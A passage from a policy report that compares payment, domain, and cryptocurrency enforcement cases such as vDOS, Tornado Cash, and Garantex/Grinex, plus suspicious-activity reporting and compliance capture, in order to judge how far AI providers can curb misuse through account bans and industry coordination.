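The most detailed evidence comes from vDOS, whose customer database an intruder copied and passed on. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, reports that vDOS earned more than $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. The records cover the periods before and after PayPal's action, so the researchers could compare the same customers' behavior in both.

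According to figures reported by KrebsOnSecurity (2017), vDOS took in more than $42,000 in the month before the action and just over $20,000 in its last full month of records. Its attacks fell by about 40%, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000, although the attack records are incomplete and probably miss the true peak.

In August 2015, vDOS's income from PayPal fell $12,458 (44%) below its average for the previous five months. Income from Bitcoin rose by $6,360, making up for about half of the loss. The operators then tried other card payment processors, which brought in $18,167 in September 2015 but only $1,700 in June 2016, probably because the processors found out what vDOS was and closed its accounts.

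Pandey, Brunt and McCoy's *Undermining Cybercrime* used the same database to track customers and found that those who had paid through regulated methods such as PayPal were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. KrebsOnSecurity adds that most of them never came back. The rise in Bitcoin income may therefore have come partly from new customers, or from a minority who switched and bought expensive subscriptions.

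This is the strongest evidence in the payments research that blocked users give up, but it covers only one seller. vDOS's database doesn't show whether customers who left stopped attacking people or moved to another booter that still had a working PayPal account.

### Police seize the domains

A later operation allowed researchers to measure the whole market. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two waves in which police in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands seized booters' web domains and redirected visitors to a warning page. Companies such as the registrar Namecheap helped with the seizures.

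In December 2022 the police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters. Vu and colleagues found that 25 of the services came back under new domains, half of them within 19 hours, and that the other 23 never did. In May 2023 the police seized the domains of 11 booters, nine of which they had also targeted in December. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours.

The services that came back after the first wave got 80–90% less traffic at their new sites than before, even though most of the new addresses closely resembled the old ones. Attacks fell much less. Vu and colleagues used counts of DDoS attacks from companies, from decoy machines that record attack traffic, and from the booters' own published totals. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, for about six weeks at most, and part of that fall may have been a normal Christmas lull. The second wave had no clear effect.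 New, smaller booters appeared, and the two biggest survivors, which by their own figures were responsible for more than half of all attacks, kept operating throughout.

Sites can lose 80–90% of their traffic while attacks recover within weeks, so the halved revenue of one booter, vDOS, may also exaggerate how much harm PayPal prevented. A customer who lost a booter's web address only had to find a new address or another booter, and about a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them. PayPal, by contrast, acted against many booters at once, so customers who wanted to pay through it had fewer alternatives.

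Blocking payments also became less effective over time. Vu and colleagues write that earlier enforcement had pushed booters from cards to cryptocurrency, and Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025), in a conference talk on the same research, say that buyers often pay that way. Most customers in 2015 would not learn to use Bitcoin, but ten years later paying in cryptocurrency was ordinary. PayPal's action reduced the harm for a while, but it probably also helped create a booter market that no longer depends on PayPal.

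### Whether AI suppliers have the same power

None of these studies discusses AI, so any lesson for AI suppliers rests on comparing conditions in the two industries. Enforcement against card payments worked best where sellers had few alternatives, customers would not go to extra trouble to buy from them, complainants could identify the exact account, and someone could punish the bank.

Only a few companies offer the strongest hosted models, much as only a few banks were willing to serve spammers. But spammers were vulnerable because replacing a bank took weeks and cost them their held-back revenue. A person whose AI account is closed can often open another in minutes and lose little more than unused credit, so in this respect an AI account is more like a domain name than a merchant account. Banks also checked merchants carefully because they were liable for a bad merchant's debts, and a model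 developer usually has no such liability for a bad customer. Know-your-customer checks would make closed accounts slower to replace, but would also burden lawful users somewhat. Substitutes are already scarce for someone who needs many advanced chips or wants to copy a particular model.

Identifying the responsible account is harder with AI than with card payments. A test purchase worked because the card network's record of it identified the seller's bank. The victim of an AI-assisted intrusion has no such record, so usually only the provider can connect the harm to an account. If a wrongdoer sells a service built on someone else's model, an investigator could do something partly similar to a test purchase by subscribing, sending an unusual request through the service, and asking the likely providers which account it came from. This would require providers to keep logs and to answer, and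 it would fail if the service ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

Enforcement also depends on someone continuing to complain. The software manufacturer pursued each new account because every counterfeit competed with its own product. An AI developer has a similar motive when a rival copies its model. But the victims of fraud or hacking are scattered, and most will never have the evidence or the money to pursue the same offender through account after account.

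The biggest difference between card payments and AI is the power to punish those who break the rules. Levchenko and colleagues doubted that the sellers' trade was illegal in some of the countries where the sellers' banks operated. Visa could act anyway, because a bank in Latvia or Mauritius had to accept Visa's rules to take Visa payments. No similar network has power over AI developers and compute providers. A developer can impose terms on firms that resell its model, and a government can fine companies within its reach, but neither has power over a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights.

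PayPal ran its own network and chose to cooperate, which shows that an intermediary may act without the threat of a fine. Cloudflare, which shields websites from attack, is a contrary example from the same study. All 15 booters whose attack methods Karami and colleagues examined used it to protect their own sites. The researchers reported this to Cloudflare in June 2014 and had received no answer by the time they wrote their paper. Eight years later, Cloudflare helped the police with the seizures. An AI provider might behave like either company, depending on what its managers think they stand to lose.

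The hardest advantage to reproduce is that booter customers were reluctant to take extra trouble. Booters depended on large numbers of casual buyers, many of whom the police believed to be minors. In 2017 and 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that DDoS attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stayed level for about six months while attacks elsewhere grew, and that the effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped. People who can be put off by an advertisement are probably unwilling to open a cryptocurrency account to pay for attacks.

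Most serious misuse of AI does not depend on casual buyers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that replacing a blocked service takes an hour. A booter with 3,000 customers loses 2,700 of them if nine in ten won't spend the hour. An extortionist who expects $50,000 from a victim spends the hour and carries on. The intruders who used three different developers' models to run their attacks were in the extortionist's position, since only the people who stood to gain had to put up with the inconvenience.

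Even when a wrongdoer sells to the public, cutting off its model may have less effect than cutting off PayPal had. A booter that lost PayPal had to ask every customer to learn a new way to pay. A scam-writing service can switch models once for all its customers, who may notice only a change in quality. Blocking the service's payments would still force each customer to find another way to pay, so card companies may have more power than model developers over services such as sexual deepfake sites.

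## Evidence from cryptocurrency enforcement

The booters that lost access to PayPal turned to cryptocurrency, which people can send one another without a bank or a card network. Thousands of computers keep a shared public record of the transfers, called a blockchain, and no single company can refuse a customer or undo a payment. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, people can also publish *smart contracts*, which are programs that the network runs and that can hold money. A programmer can write a contract so that nobody, including the programmer, can change it or switch it off.

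Most people still reach this system through firms that governments can regulate, so a government can put pressure on those firms even if it can't withdraw the software. Exchanges swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Issuers of stablecoins, tokens that track a currency such as the dollar, can often freeze the tokens held at a particular address. Other firms host the websites, or front ends, that let people use a smart contract without writing code.

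### How Tornado Cash hides a payment

Anyone who knows a person's Ethereum address can look up every payment to and from it. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the example of someone collecting money for a surprise party who doesn't want the guest of honour to see the payments. Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, is a *mixer*, a service that breaks the visible link between the sending and receiving addresses.

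A user pays a fixed amount, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a contract that pools it with identical deposits from other people. The user's software generates a random secret and gives the contract a scrambled version of it. Later the user sends the contract a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user knows the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. The contract then pays 1 ether to a new address. If the pool holds 1,000 deposits from different people, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of matching the withdrawal to the right one, but if it holds a single deposit, the match is certain and the user has no privacy.

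A thief laundering stolen coins needs the same service as the party planner, and depends just as much on other people using the pool. In 2020 the developers made the mixer's contracts unchangeable and published the code for its website, so nobody could shut the mixer down after that.

### What the sanctions did to its use

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury said the mixer had laundered more than $7 billion. After one of its founders was convicted, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York put the criminal proceeds at more than $1 billion (*Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*). The difference between the two figures matters because the sanctions applied to lawful users as well as thieves.

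Brownworth and colleagues compared use of the Ethereum pools before and after the announcement, with data from January 2020 to December 2023:

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses making withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The contracts worked as before, but the main websites went offline and some exchanges began to block transactions involving Tornado Cash addresses. People who wanted to keep using the mixer had to reach it another way, such as by typing commands to the contract directly, and Americans who did so broke the law. The study can't separate the effect of the inconvenience from that of the legal threat. It also doesn't show whether those who left were launderers or people who wanted privacy for ordinary reasons.

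Some Tornado Cash users probably went elsewhere after the sanctions. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) describes activity at a rival mixer that looked like privacy-seeking users switching from Tornado Cash. It also found that 487 addresses deposited about $62.6 million into Tornado Cash in the first eight weeks after the sanctions, an average of nearly $130,000 each. Only 75 had made a deposit before. The other 412 may not have belonged to new users, since anyone can create an address for free. The sums suggest that some of the people who kept using Tornado Cash were moving large amounts.

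The size of a mixer's pools matters more to a launderer than its weekly traffic, and the evidence on pool size conflicts. Brownworth and colleagues found that users rushed to withdraw at first, but that balances recovered in 2023, and that every pool except the largest, for deposits of 100 ether, ended up fuller on average than before the sanctions. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, followed the mixer on three blockchains until June 2025. They report that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their more than 200,000 ether within 18 months, and that balances were still falling in 2025.

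Cristodaro and colleagues' own table of transactions, however, implies that the Ethereum pools shrank. Subtracting all withdrawals from all deposits leaves about 148,000 ether in June 2025, a fall of roughly a quarter. The table also casts doubt on their claim that activity fell by more than 90% within a month. It lists about 202,000 Ethereum deposits over the mixer's whole life, far too few for the average of 3,800 a week that they give for the period before the sanctions. The New York study's 72% fall in transactions is therefore the better estimate for Ethereum. Cristodaro and colleagues are more useful on how long the effect lasted, because their data show that traffic was still low three months after the sanctions ended.

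The sanctions drove away most of the traffic for nearly three years but reduced the remaining users' privacy much less. Neither study measured how much stolen money got through.

### The courts and the block builders

Even a contract that nobody controls needs somebody to process its transactions. Ethereum adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds. Specialist firms called builders assemble most blocks, and a randomly chosen participant called the proposer picks which one to add to the record. Twelve builders produced about 79% of the blocks that Brownworth and colleagues examined, which made them look like a possible chokepoint.

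For the first year after the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, most builders did not exclude its transactions. The share of blocks containing them rose, perhaps because it was unclear whether the sanctions applied to builders. Six Ethereum users had sued the Treasury, arguing that it had no authority to sanction software. A federal court ruled for the Treasury on 17 August 2023, and by the end of that month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun excluding Tornado Cash transactions.

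This had little effect on users, because one large firm, Titan Builder, kept including their transactions. Titan built 10.6% of blocks, so a user whom every other builder refused would have waited about two minutes on average. Brownworth and colleagues consider this fragile, since the mixer had come to depend heavily on one company. But anyone may become a builder, so another firm could have replaced Titan if it had stopped.

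Proposers earned 15–23% less in priority fees, the tips that users offer for faster processing, from blocks that included Tornado Cash transactions, so money doesn't explain why some firms kept processing them. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the motive was philosophical. Cooperation was strongest among users and weakened with each step away from them. Most builders eventually complied, but the two largest proposers never did, and none of the roughly 7,500 computers that keep copies of the ledger appears to have rejected a block over Tornado Cash.

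The users won in November 2024 at the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which foreigners have an interest, and the court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues found no visible rebound in the weekly figures, though their abstract mentions a limited one. People who had found other arrangements, or who still feared the law, had little reason to return to a mixer with fewer users.

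Prosecutors had more success against the developers. A Dutch court convicted one of them, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) took the verdict as a warning to developers and operators of mixers to find out whether they need a licence. Such convictions may discourage other developers, but they can't affect the existing contract, which runs without its developers.

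### An exchange replaced by its successor

Authorities can act against an exchange much more easily than against a smart contract, because an exchange has staff, servers and a bank account. Garantex, founded in 2019, became one of the largest exchanges in Russia. Customers could swap rubles for cryptocurrency at its offices in Moscow and St Petersburg, according to The Record's *US updates sanctions on Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex*. The US Treasury sanctioned Garantex in April 2022 for helping to launder money from ransomware and online drug markets, but it kept operating for almost three more years.

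The U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation* describes a case of evasion rather than displacement. Garantex moved its working funds to new addresses every day so that American exchanges would not recognise them and block the transactions. According to the department, Garantex processed at least $96 billion between April 2019 and its closure.

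In March 2025 American agents seized Garantex's web domains, German and Finnish police took its servers, and the authorities froze more than $26 million. Tether, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDT, helped the authorities. Garantex's successor, Grinex, had already registered in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024, according to *Sanctioned Russian Exchange Grinex and Kyrgyzstani Exchange TokenSpot Hit*, an analysis by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs. Garantex had begun moving funds into A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the ruble, in January 2025.

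Days after the seizure, Telegram channels linked to Garantex were advertising Grinex. Grinex gave former Garantex customers A7A5 equal to their frozen balances, so the freeze gave them a reason to move to the new exchange. Syrotin (2025), of the tracing firm Global Ledger, found that within weeks Grinex had taken in more than $1.2 billion in USDT and paid out as much.

The Treasury sanctioned Grinex too, on 14 August 2025, and the effect is unusually easy to follow. Sypalo (2026), in *Grinex Processed $16.54B Before Suspension*, gives Global Ledger's totals for the periods before and after, and for the part that passed through centralised exchanges, the large companies that hold customers' coins for them. Dividing those totals by five and a half months before the sanctions and eight months after gives these monthly averages:

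| Monthly volume at Grinex | Before sanctions | After sanctions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| To and from centralised exchanges | $651 million | $167 million | −74% |
| By other routes | $674 million | $989 million | +47% |
| Total | $1,325 million | $1,156 million | −13% |

The large exchanges evidently acted, since their dealings with Grinex fell by about $484 million a month. But Grinex's business by other routes grew by about $315 million, offsetting roughly 65% of the loss. If trading volume is a fair guide to harm, the harm was partly displaced, and the net reduction was far smaller than the exchanges' own records would show.

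The 65% is a rough figure. Grinex was a new business that might have grown faster without sanctions, in which case the sanctions achieved more than the table shows. Trade in A7A5 included a lot of wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy, and this inflates the "other routes". On the other hand, some of the money on those routes may still have reached the large exchanges through unlabelled addresses. Global Ledger also sells tracing tools, so it benefits when hidden flows look large.

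The crypto exchange Grinex kept trading through eight months of sanctions, but stopped on 16 April 2026 after thieves took at least $13 million of its customers' money. It blamed foreign intelligence services but offered no evidence, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia-Linked Crypto Exchange Grinex Says Lost Over $13Mln in Cyberattack* (2026).

Other services were already doing similar work. The Hacker News (2026) cites an estimate by the tracing firm Elliptic that Rapira, an exchange registered in Georgia with an office in Moscow, had traded more than $72 million directly with Grinex. TRM Labs believes that TokenSpot, another Kyrgyz exchange, is a front for Garantex. After the same thieves attacked TokenSpot, it closed only briefly. ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* (2025) describes a third service, MKAN Coin, which swaps cryptocurrency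 for cash through Telegram and has branches from Spain to Thailand. Researchers at Transparency International Russia found leaked documents linking MKAN Coin to a former chief executive of Garantex.

### How far customer checks reach

Exchanges in most large economies must verify their customers, as banks do, and report suspicious activity. Under the *Travel Rule*, when a customer sends more than about $1,000 in coins to a customer of another exchange, the sender's exchange must also give the recipient's exchange both people's details. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended this rule from banks to cryptocurrency firms in 2019.

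The rule works when there is a law-abiding firm at each end of a transfer. But a customer can withdraw coins to a wallet that no company runs and send them on from there. The exchange knows who made the withdrawal, but no second firm receives the details or checks the next recipient. The rule also relies on each exchange knowing whom it is dealing with, so Garantex benefited greatly from changing its addresses every day. Syrotin found Grinex trading with dozens of licensed exchanges, many of which enforced identity checks. Those checks could confirm a customer's identity without showing that the coins came from a sanctioned exchange.

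In October 2024, Transparency International Russia tested the checks at Exved, a payment service that the US later sanctioned along with Grinex. Its researchers posed as a Hong Kong electronics exporter with a Russian buyer. They signed up over Telegram in 30 minutes. A compliance officer who worked with Exved's Russian agent told them that "tailored documentation" would help keep a bank from flagging the payments. The agent then gave them an address that had received money from a sanctioned Garantex wallet.

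Exchanges that want to comply sometimes refuse everyone in a risky group. *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that KuCoin was the third large exchange in October 2026 to announce restrictions on users in those countries. Such a broad refusal keeps out launderers who give their real location, but also a great many people who have done nothing wrong. Some of these lawful users will presumably move to local exchanges that run fewer checks, giving those exchanges more lawful business among which to hide illicit transactions.

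### Released weights and the missing exit

Published model weights are like the Tornado Cash contracts because nobody can withdraw them. Cloud companies are like exchanges because they are identifiable firms that can turn customers away. The sites where people download models or run them in a browser are like front ends.

The fall in Tornado Cash traffic suggests that front ends matter even when the software behind them cannot be shut down. If the sites that make an open-weight model easy to use stopped offering it, many casual users would probably give up. The effect on determined users would be weaker than it was for Tornado Cash, because they could keep running a downloaded model without returning to any provider, while every Tornado Cash payment has to go through a public network.

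As with builders, a blocked user probably needs only one willing cloud host. If nine in ten compute providers refused a hacker, the hacker would rent from one of the rest, after some searching and perhaps at a higher price. The Grinex figures suggest that hackers would also move to hosts that investigators know less about.

Sanctions on a mixer could hinder launderers by scaring off lawful users, because launderers would have fewer deposits to hide among. Scaring lawful users away from an open-weight model would deprive them of a useful tool without hindering scammers, because the model's answers don't depend on how many other people use it.

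The law might also treat models differently from Tornado Cash's contracts. The appeals court relied on the fact that nobody owned the contracts, whereas a model usually has a known developer who publishes it under a licence. A government may therefore find it easier to restrict a model than Tornado Cash. But a ruling against the developer would not retrieve copies already distributed, so the power to restrict a model is most useful before publication.

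The most important difference is that exchanges can still act after the crime. Stolen cryptocurrency is of limited use until someone exchanges it for money, and the blockchain keeps its history for anyone to check, so an exchange can refuse coins years after the theft. Garantex's customers found replacements for their exchange, but each replacement was a business with staff and wallets that investigators could trace. Once a model has written working malicious code, the user can use it without exchanging it for anything, and the code carries no record of where it came from. A developer can build a hidden watermark into a model's text, but someone running the weights on their own machine can usually remove it. AI suppliers therefore have to stop misuse before or during the request, which they can't do when the model runs on a private computer.

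Criminals who misuse AI for profit can still be stopped when they try to collect the money. An extortionist who uses an AI agent to break into a company will probably demand the ransom in cryptocurrency, and will then face the same exchanges and stablecoin issuers as any other thief. Those firms can refuse the money without knowing that a model was involved, so better enforcement there would reduce AI-assisted extortion even if every hacker switched to open-weight models. It would not stop a man making fake nudes of a colleague or someone seeking help with a weapon, because neither is trying to collect money.

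Distillation is a partial exception among the kinds of misuse that depend on a model's answers, because the copier still needs chips to train on the answers it has collected. A chip seller or compute provider can therefore still refuse to serve the copier after the model has given its answers.

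## Compliance capture: when enforcement serves the intermediary

*Compliance capture* occurs when enforcement handed to a firm comes to protect or benefit the firm instead of reducing the harm. This can happen even when the firm follows every rule. For example, a cryptocurrency exchange that refuses every customer in Russia lowers its legal risk whether or not this makes money laundering harder.

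In regulatory capture, an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Compliance capture starts once a firm takes over the work of enforcement, so it can happen even under a sincere and independent regulator. It also differs from ordinary caution, as when a bank protects both itself and the victims by turning away a customer whose money is probably stolen. Over-blocking is a common result of compliance capture, but honest mistakes also cause it. A captured firm may also block too little by pursuing only the misuse that costs it money.

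One sign of compliance capture is that refusals rise and fall with the firm's legal exposure while the harm stays the same. This isn't conclusive, because a firm that had been too lax ought to refuse more people after a fine.

### Why a firm refuses too many people

Regulators fine banks for letting money launderers through, but rarely for closing a lawful customer's account by mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI provider earns $100 from each lawful customer and expects each misuser it keeps to cost it $9,900 in penalties and bad publicity. It would then make the most money by closing any account with more than a 1% chance of belonging to a misuser.

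But a lawful customer who loses an account also loses, say, $900 worth of time and work. If a misuser does $9,900 of harm to victims, closing an account does more good than harm only when the chance of misuse is above about 9%. Closing accounts with a 1% to 9% chance of misuse protects the provider at a net cost to everyone else.

Displacement widens the gap. If 70% of the blocked harm resumes elsewhere at 60% strength, each ban prevents only $5,742 of harm to victims, and the break-even chance rises to about 15%. The provider still saves the full $9,900, because it no longer bears the costs of a misuser who has moved to a rival.

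The same arithmetic can also make a provider too lenient. If it expected misuse by a customer to cost it only $100, it would keep anyone who was less than 50% likely to be a misuser.

### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Firms that must report suspicious customers face similar incentives. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled a government that depends on a bank to point out suspicious transfers. The model runs as follows:

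1. A transfer is either laundering or lawful. The bank can pay to monitor it, and then gets a signal, high or low, that is right more often than not.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report. A report conveys that the bank is suspicious but not how suspicious.
3. The government sees whether there is a report and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting a lawful transfer.

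Take 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and a signal that is right 90% of the time (the numbers are illustrative):

| | Laundering | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High signal | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Low signal | 10 | 810 | 820 |

If the bank reports only the 180 transfers with a high signal, half of the reported transfers are laundering. Under Takáts's formulas, the government should then concentrate on those 180. With one choice of costs and benefits, it learns the truth about 80% of the reported transfers and 2% of the rest, or 160 in all, and catches 72 launderers. If the bank reports all 1,000, the reports don't help the government choose where to look. It still learns the truth about 160 transfers, but they are spread evenly, so it catches only 16 launderers, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing.

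Which of these happens depends on the size of the fine. A low-signal transfer has a 1.2% chance of being laundering, and the government has a 2% chance of finding out if the bank doesn't report it, so the bank's expected loss from not reporting is about 0.024% of the fine. If a report costs $50 to file, the bank starts reporting everything once the fine exceeds about $210,000. If monitoring costs $10 a transfer, a fine below about $10,800 is too small to make the bank monitor. Useful fines are therefore between about $10,800 and $210,000.

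Counterintuitively, the model implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more, which already raises the bank's chance of being caught. Cheaper reporting can also make things worse. If software cut the cost of a report from $50 to $5, a fine of about $21,000 would be enough to make the bank report everything. Below about $1.40 a report, no fine would make it both monitor transactions and choose which to report. AI providers could face the same problem, because their software could draft reports to the police at almost no cost.

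### Reports filed and reports used

In the United States, banks and some other firms must file a *suspicious activity report* when a transaction of $5,000 or more gives them reason to suspect crime. Takáts found that the available figures for 1996–2004 fitted the model. Fines rose steeply, and banks' reports grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But this is a single short series, and other things changed in those years. For instance, prosecutors may have moved to terrorism cases after the September 2001 attacks.

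The reports have kept multiplying. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a study by the US Congress's audit office, counted more than 2.3 million in 2019. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the Treasury bureau that collects them, counts 4.3 million in 2022 and 4.8 million in 2025. Estimates of how many of them help investigators vary widely with the measure:

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
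|---|---|---|
| Reports that led law enforcement to contact the bank (large banks, 2017) | Median of 4% | Police can use a report without contacting the bank |
| Reports naming subjects of five FBI programmes (2025) | About 20,000, or 0.4% of all reports | Leaves out every other agency |
| Tax agency's criminal investigations that began with a bank filing (2025) | 11.7% | Includes routine reports of large cash payments |
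| Tax agency's criminal investigations whose main subject appeared in a bank filing (2025) | 88.6% | The filing may have added nothing |

The 4% comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 of the lobby group's member banks. The banks reviewed about 16 million automated alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 reports. Banks want lighter rules, so the institute had a reason to choose an unflattering measure, just as FinCEN has a reason to choose flattering ones. In 2021, Congress ordered the Justice Department to publish how often the reports contributed to arrests and convictions. GAO found that none of the agencies the department asked had supplied those figures.

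So the true share is unknown, and a low share wouldn't prove Takáts right. Real reports contain a written account as well as an alarm, and officials searched the database of bank filings 63.9 million times in 2025. A useless report does less damage than in Takáts's model, because an investigator who searches for a name never sees it.

Italian evidence also counts against the more pessimistic reading of the model. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to report more, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts if the pressure on Italian banks had been below the useful range before the inspections. Regulators face the harder question of whether the pressure they apply is below or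 above that range.

### Dropping whole groups of customers

Closing an account spares a bank the cost of monitoring it. The banks in the institute's survey rated about 2.36 million customers "high risk". They reported a median of roughly 6% of these customers to the authorities, and law enforcement inquired about 0.3% of them. A bank that dropped the whole category would lose more than 300 customers for each one who interested the police. Banks say they can't tell in advance which customer that will be, and that checking is expensive. In a separate study of 11 banks, GAO found that verifying identities made up 29% of compliance costs and filing reports made up 28%.

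US banks' treatment of cannabis sellers, which are legal in many states but not under federal law, shows how an intermediary can both report customers and refuse them. According to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), about 80% of the reports on these businesses record only that the customer sells cannabis, with no other sign of wrongdoing. Another 13% record that the bank has ended the relationship.

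Sometimes the pressure comes from officials. Under Operation Choke Point, which ran from 2013 to 2017, the US Justice Department pursued banks and payment processors that handled money for fraudulent merchants. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million in 2014 after prosecutors accused it of ignoring signs of fraud. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, had published a list of risky merchant types that included lawful gun shops and payday lenders alongside Ponzi schemes. It withdrew the list in 2014. The Justice Department maintained that it was targeting fraud, not lawful trades, and the banks that closed accounts could say they were doing what their supervisors wanted. Both defences may be true, but a bank that reads such a list has little reason to work out which gun shops are honest. The number of lawful firms that lost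 their accounts is unknown.

President Trump's August 2025 executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), cites the operation as an abuse. It also accuses banks of joining government-directed surveillance of conservatives, giving the example of officials suggesting that banks flag payments containing the word "MAGA". The order directs regulators to act against "politicized or unlawful debanking". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) noted that regulators had supported some of the best-known cases, and questioned how the order could lawfully limit banks' choice of customers.

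Regulators began by restricting their own supervisors. A final rule in force since June 2026 bars the FDIC and another banking regulator from criticising a bank over "reputation risk", the risk that a customer will make the bank look bad (FDIC, 2026). The agencies argued that nobody could measure this risk, that their ratings of it hadn't helped to predict bank failures, and that it let supervisors act on personal dislikes. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February 2026 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). These rules remove one source of pressure to refuse customers, but a bank can still refuse a customer for commercial reasons if the trouble outweighs the fees.

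In July 2025 the game stores Steam and itch.io removed or hid sexual games after an Australian campaign group urged payment companies to stop serving the stores. Some of the games depicted rape or incest, but itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, and allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had spoken to payment processors and their banks, which had then cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage its brand. Each firm in the chain could attribute the decision to another. Developers who had broken no law had nobody to appeal to, because the store had not set the rule.

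### What an AI provider gains by enforcing

AI providers are seldom liable for their customers' misuse, so reputation matters more to them than fines, and they have the most reason to act on misuse that would make the news. Publicly reporting the hackers they catch also earns them credit with governments that are deciding how to regulate them. They have less reason to act on small frauds against scattered victims, which bring neither embarrassment nor credit.

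How revenue affects enforcement depends on the customer. One person's subscription is worth little compared with the damage from a scandal, so the provider loses almost nothing by closing the account on thin evidence. A corporate customer that spends millions will probably get a phone call first. Distillation threatens the value of the model itself by copying it, so closing the accounts linked to Alibaba served Anthropic's commercial interest directly. It may have served the public too, if the copied model would have had weaker safeguards. But vigorous enforcement against distillation is poor evidence that a provider would be as vigorous when misuse endangered only other people.

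Costly rules can also give large firms an advantage over smaller rivals. GAO reported that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the smaller banks it reviewed and less than 1% at the larger ones. A duty to check identities and monitor every request would probably also burden smaller AI firms more, because a monitoring system costs nearly as much to build for a thousand customers as for a million. A large developer that asks for such rules may sincerely want them and still benefit from the burden on smaller competitors. Critics make a similar charge against closed-model firms that warn about open weights.

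A person whom a provider bans by mistake may lose saved work, unused credit and the use of any software that depends on the account. Anthropic and OpenAI accept appeals through online forms, but each company judges appeals against its own bans and need not show its evidence. The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of mistaken bans because many innocent people open an account with a rival instead of appealing, and some guilty people appeal.

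### Agreements between rivals

A ban works better if a misuser can't switch to a competitor, which gives AI companies a reason to act together. Competition law makes them wary of doing so, because rivals can also use a joint safety policy to limit what customers get.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini make that accusation about the pace of AI development in a lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of all such subscribers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the case centres on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions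 less valuable.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also point to a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, but object to "collective restraint" as a substitute for "individual accountability". To win, they will have to prove an actual agreement, and public expressions of support are weak evidence of one. The case does not concern banning customers, but how a court distinguishes safety discussions from an unlawful agreement could affect companies' willingness to coordinate bans.

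Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. Altman is probably right about some kinds of cooperation. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to break competition law, and that reasoning applies to sharing a list of malicious code or servers. An agreement not to serve a named customer is much riskier, because joint boycotts have long been suspect under competition law.

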